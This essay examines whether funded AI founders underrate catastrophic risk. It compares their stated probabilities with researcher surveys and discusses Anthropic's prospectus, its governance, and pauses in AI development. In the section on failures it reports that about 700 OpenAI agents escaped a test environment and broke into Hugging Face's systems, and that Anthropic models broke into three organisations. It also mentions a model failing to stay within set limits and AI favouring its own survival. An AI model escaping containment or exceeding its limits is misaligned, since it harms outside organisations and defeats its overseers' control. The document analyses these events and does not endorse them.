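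### Which of the earlier models apply

Founders don't get their jobs by winning promotion contests, so Goel and Thakor's model doesn't explain how they first get funded. Something like a contest may develop later, when investors compare AI companies by how capable their models are. A company that spends less on safety can put more staff and computers into improving its models, and until something goes wrong, investors see only the better model. Like the manager who sells flood insurance, the founder then benefits whether or not she understands the danger.

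The view that investors mistake confidence for quality applies more directly, at least to a founder's first investment. Hu and Ma found that lively pitches attracted money, but a founder's liveliness about a product is weak evidence of what she thinks about catastrophe. A founder who describes her technology as dangerous is also claiming that it is powerful, so she might sound both worried about it and confident in it. The more strongly founders' confidence in their business correlates with their confidence in safety, the more an investor who wants the first will also get the second. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation among AI founders.

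Contracts can't separate founders by their views on catastrophe the way Landier and Thesmar's loans separate optimists from realists. Suppose one founder puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 25%. Each multiplies the expected value of every contract by the chance that anyone will be alive to pay, 99% for one and 75% for the other, so both rank the contracts the same way and choose the same one. Adding a large penalty if the AI causes extinction wouldn't separate them either, because nobody could collect it and both founders would sign as readily.

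Bernardo and Welch's argument that a group gains from having a few overconfident members depends on failures staying local, so it could still apply to smaller failures. If an overconfident founder releases an AI model that breaks into another company's systems, her competitors learn something about how such models behave. But in Tan's model, even a serious accident of this kind would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

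## What funded AI founders have said and done about catastrophic risk

Nobody knows the true chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so we can only judge whether a founder underrates it by comparison with another group's estimates or a particular argument. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, almost everyone who runs an AI company underrates the risk, but if Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are right, the founders who warn about it are too worried. Even the outcome may not show who was right, because someone who puts the risk at 20% still thinks AI will probably turn out well.

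### What the founders say now

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026 he told CNN that he no longer found a single figure helpful. As NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports, he said there was some chance of things going wrong, though "not all that high", and that the chance would be very low on the right path and higher on the wrong one.

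Separate estimates like these still imply an overall risk. Suppose the risk is 2% if companies and governments cooperate and 30% if they don't. A founder who thinks cooperation is 60% likely should put the overall risk at 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30%, or 13.2%. One who thinks it is 90% likely should put the risk at 4.8%. The two founders agree about the technology, so if the second is wrong, she is too optimistic about other people.

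Sam Altman of OpenAI avoided giving a figure for the risk of extinction in an interview that Fortune published on 12 September 2026. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that, when asked about a 10% chance, he said he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that companies and governments should treat a risk of that size as intolerable. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he also said OpenAI had never taken a 10% risk of destroying humanity and never would. That claim implies a rough estimate, because he can know the risk has stayed below 10% only if he can put an upper limit on it.

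Sam Altman's tone has changed more than once. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI in 2015, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Windows Central's *We have this magic, Not magic* reports that in December 2024 he said he had faith that researchers would find a way to avoid disaster, and described himself as "a little bit too optimistic by nature". The remark doesn't prove that he is too optimistic, and people who know they lean that way can correct for it.

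Elon Musk, who founded xAI, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20% in March 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) reports that he kept to that range in an interview with The Economist in July 2026. But Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！马斯克：别按停止键 享受这段旅程* (2026) reports that the interviewer put the range to him and he didn't deny it, which is weaker evidence of what he now thinks. Later in 2026, at a summit in Los Angeles, he warned that the risks would grow unless companies took more precautions. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (2026) reports that he wanted the leading developers to test one another's models before release.

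Three other prominent founders have been less specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's proposals for slowing down, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in mid-September 2026 that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although he pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, told The Guardian in an older interview that if developers failed to program the first human-level systems correctly, natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first.

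### How the figures compare

AI researchers are a useful comparison group for founders because at least some of them could have started an AI company and didn't. AI Impacts, a research organisation, published its third survey of AI researchers in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the 2,778 participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more.

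Staff at the companies have also given estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports one from September 2026 by Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI systems act on human values) at Anthropic. The table also includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose figure comes from IBTimes UK.

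| Who | What might happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, before he stopped giving a figure | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | No date | 10–25% |
| Musk | AI-driven catastrophe | No date | 10–20% |
| Legg | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | 5–50% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI contributes to human extinction | Thirty years | About 10% |
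| Middle of the AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | 5% |

Amodei and Musk therefore look more worried than the typical AI researcher, so neither underrates the risk if "underrates" means giving a lower figure than researchers do.

The figures don't all refer to the same event or the same period. A civilisation-scale catastrophe could leave most people alive, so a 10–25% chance of one may imply a lower chance of extinction. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and a 10% risk over thirty years is about 0.35% a year. On that assumption, Hubinger's estimate of the annual risk is at least three times Hinton's, although their headline figures are almost the same.

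The survey may also overstate researchers' concern. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and only about 14% took part. If people who put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to answer as the others, they would make up half of the respondents but only a third of those invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a pessimistic view. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. If the survey does overstate concern, the gap between researchers' estimates of the risk and the higher ones given by Amodei and Musk is wider than it appears.

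Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of figures. They think the chance of catastrophe is far above 50%, and they compare an executive who says 20% to a first-time bridge builder who admits to a small chance of delays because he can't deny the risk altogether. Agreement among founders, employees and researchers wouldn't refute their view, because all three groups chose to work on AI.

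### Specialised companies and Big Tech

By late 2024, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly said that AI could lead to human extinction, while most chiefs of the largest technology companies had dismissed or played down the possibility. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical".

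Musk, who also ran Tesla, was the only head of a very large technology company to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Sundar Pichai of Google said in 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

The warnings of catastrophe came from founders of specialised companies, who had to raise billions from outsiders to build AI. Microsoft and Google could pay for much of it from their existing businesses. If raising money for AI favoured people who dismiss catastrophe, one would expect the opposite pattern.

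This comparison can't isolate the effect of investors, though. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason to start a company that works only on AI, and also more reason to fear AI. Huang and Zuckerberg are founders too, but their first investors weren't judging their views on AI. The heads of large listed companies have also long had lawyers and regulators to worry about, so their public statements may reveal less of what they think.

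### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public prospectus of October 2026 is a harder test of what the company will say about risk than an interview, because the company was asking for money and the law required it to disclose what could go wrong. It devoted 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, to risk. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk for its own listing, Boston 25 News reports. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus that circulated in September devoted 80 of 261 pages to risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*.

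In the fuller passage given by Boston 25 News, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight. Because the warning is conditional, a reader could agree with it and still think Anthropic's own models were safe.

The length of a company's list of risks is also weak evidence of what the founders believe. Shareholders can sue a company for omitting an important risk but seldom for disclosing one, so lawyers have good reason to list everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

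Mowshowitz puts more weight on how Anthropic described the danger and what it promised to do. He argues that it treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless of what others did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He may be right that the company played down the danger, but prospectuses are usually written in flat language, and a very worried founder might well have signed the same text.

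Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic said it must achieve or lose to its rivals. Yet CBS News reports that Anthropic also warned investors that this process could pass flaws undetected from one model to the next and produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

Anthropic also acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI accident. Limited liability would protect the company's shareholders from having to cover what the company and its insurers couldn't.

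### What investors paid, and what they can't change

In the September draft, Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice what private investors had valued it at in May. It priced the offering on 18 November at $83 a share, for a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares available, even though technology shares were falling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. About half of the institutions that applied got no shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

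By the day Anthropic priced its IPO, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed a statement calling the company reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). In the same article, an analyst at Morningstar, an investment research firm, valued the shares at $92 and told investors not to ignore the risks, naming competition, the cost of running the models and the need to keep growing fast. Strong demand for the shares doesn't show that buyers disbelieved the warnings, since a catastrophe would wipe out their other investments too.

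The new shareholders have little power over the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a special Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while an independent trust elects most of the board. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that the founders decide by majority how to vote their share, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

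If investors chose the wrong founders, they can't correct the mistake by voting. They may not be able to correct it by withholding further funding either, since The Irish Times reports that Anthropic expects this to be its last sale of new shares for the foreseeable future.

The same arrangement makes it easier for the founders to be cautious. Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that lower the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders can't vote the founders out for delaying a model, so if Anthropic rushes ahead, the founders can't blame shareholders alone.

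They could still say that commitments to suppliers prevent them from pausing training. *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion is due within a year. The Irish Times puts its cash after the listing at about $230 billion. That would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate even if Anthropic sold nothing, though the payments will probably rise. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, so it could afford to pause for several months, but pausing for several years would be much harder.

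Each Anthropic founder sold 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million, and kept nearly 99% of their holding, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they left too much of their wealth in their own company. That test would be unreliable here because insiders usually can't sell freely for months after a listing, and the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. It would also measure confidence in the share price, which even someone who feared extinction might have.

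### Three readings of the warnings

The simplest reading is that the founders are sincere about the risk. If so, they should be at least as worried in private as in public, accept some losses to reduce the danger, and want their rivals to slow down too.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but choose careful phrases for the press, according to NDTV. If their warnings were a sales pitch, one would expect them to sound more afraid in public than in private. Coxon had no obvious reason to protect his former employers, but someone who quits in protest may remember the most frightening conversations best.

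Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies strategically draw attention to future disasters, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. Tobacco companies, by contrast, used to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril's main example is a 2023 call for a moratorium on new language models, which Musk and other executives signed without stopping their own development. European politicians, who had been writing a law about existing harms, soon began to talk about extinction and later weakened the law.

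If the warnings are a strategy for defeating regulation, we would expect them to become louder when a law threatens the companies, and we would expect nobody to give up much money because of them. The timing Kayser-Bril describes is suggestive, but he has no direct evidence of what executives intended. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman gave his warning in 2015, both long before the European law. Opposition to regulation can't easily explain those statements, although a wish to attract worried donors might.

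Warnings can also hurt a founder's company. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A founder who publicly gives a high estimate of the risk gives such plaintiffs evidence. After the warnings of September 2026, American lawmakers from both parties called for action, which a company trying to avoid new rules would not want.

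Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some founders accept the argument for catastrophe without really expecting it to happen. They distinguish between what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they anticipate. In 2015 Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief or horror in that remark, and doubt that anyone who felt its meaning could have made it.

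If they are right, a founder's stated estimate of catastrophic risk should have little connection with what she does. She could raise it from 5% to 25% without changing her plans. But almost any conduct short of closing the company can seem to fit this idea. Testing it means finding occasions when new evidence of danger should have changed a founder's behaviour, and checking whether it did.

Musk comes closest to the pattern. He had warned about AI for a decade before he started an AI company. In 2025 he explained that AI was happening anyway and he would rather be a participant than a spectator, which could be a sincere response to what rivals would do. But in 2026 he said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*. A stop button would halt his rivals too, so their behaviour can't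 be the reason not to press it.

He may think the gamble is worth taking. If stopping would leave the world as it is, a 20% risk is worthwhile to anyone who thinks the harm of a catastrophe would be less than four times the benefit of the "incredible abundance" he expects. Most people would probably reject that gamble on behalf of humanity, but he could accept it without misjudging the probability. His choice would then reflect a preference, like that of the manager who takes large risks because she minds them less.

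### What the companies did when money was at stake

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for how much protection more powerful models need, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

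*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, from the newsletter itbb, calls Anthropic's old policy "the mast it untied". It considers five things that might make Anthropic hold back its next training run, and concludes that the policy, customers, computing partners and public shareholders can't. The fifth is the trust, which the founders and employees can overrule if Mowshowitz is right.

A founder who didn't take the danger seriously would have been glad to drop the pledge, and so would one who feared that a pause would only hand the lead to someone less careful. A founder with that fear should want everyone to slow down together, and Amodei does. On 12 September he published an essay urging the whole industry to do so. Moran quotes him saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment.

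The actual pauses have been much shorter. In August OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for about two weeks, according to OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026), and in September Altman said it had paused its most powerful training until it could make a case that continuing was safe. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Altman endorsed Amodei's call but added two days later that slowing down did not mean stopping.

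OpenAI gave up more at the end of September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The model had done poorly in safety tests, where it didn't reliably stay within the limits OpenAI set for it. The decision probably cost OpenAI sales while rivals were selling new models. It still isn't clear evidence of concern about extinction, because a company that cared only about lawsuits and angry customers would also have had good reason to wait.

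The delay to OpenAI's stock market listing is even harder to interpret. Altman told Fortune that the company wouldn't list in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". But according to Prothom Alo, the New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay, at a time when SpaceX's shares were falling. So the company had a financial reason to wait before Altman gave a safety reason. He also said he would tell investors, if necessary, that OpenAI had to act strongly against their financial interests, a promise that hasn't yet been tested at that scale.

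Anthropic went ahead with its public filing about six weeks after Amodei's essay. On the first day of trading, he promised to take as long as safety required. Taken literally, that promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, and it goes further than both the February policy and Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. If a competitor released a stronger model while Anthropic was still unsure whether its own was safe, the company would have to either break the promise or abandon its plan to keep up.

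### What the failures revealed about confidence

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the incident surprised him and was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported.

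These failures are evidence about whether the companies were too sure of their safeguards, but they are weak evidence about the probability of extinction. Suppose an executive is 90% sure that her safeguards are good, with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and allows a 10% chance that they are poor, with a 30% chance of failing. She should put the chance of a failure that year at 3.9%. If they fail, she should lower her confidence that they are good to 23%. Unless she improves them, she should put the chance of another failure in the next year at about 23% too.

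OpenAI's response was roughly of this kind, since it paused training and changed its safeguards. That suggests danger sometimes guides what founders do, but OpenAI acted only after an actual break-in. A founder who needs a failure before she takes a risk seriously can learn in time only from accidents that the company survives.

None of the three readings fits Altman's whole record. If he had been sincerely and steadily worried, he would not have sounded so relaxed in 2024, when his company was raising billions. If he had been acting strategically, he might have warned in 2015 to attract donors and reassured people in 2024 to attract investors, but he would have had little reason to sound alarmed again in 2026 while preparing to take his company public. If his beliefs had never affected his actions, he would not have held back a finished model. Perhaps he changed his mind, becoming less worried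 when AI systems seemed to behave well and more worried when they didn't.

Amodei has been more consistent, and most of what he has said and done, including Anthropic's refusal to pause alone, fits the view that he is sincere. The company's prospectus fits that view less well if Mowshowitz is right that it made the danger sound smaller to investors than Amodei does to everyone else. In September, Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.
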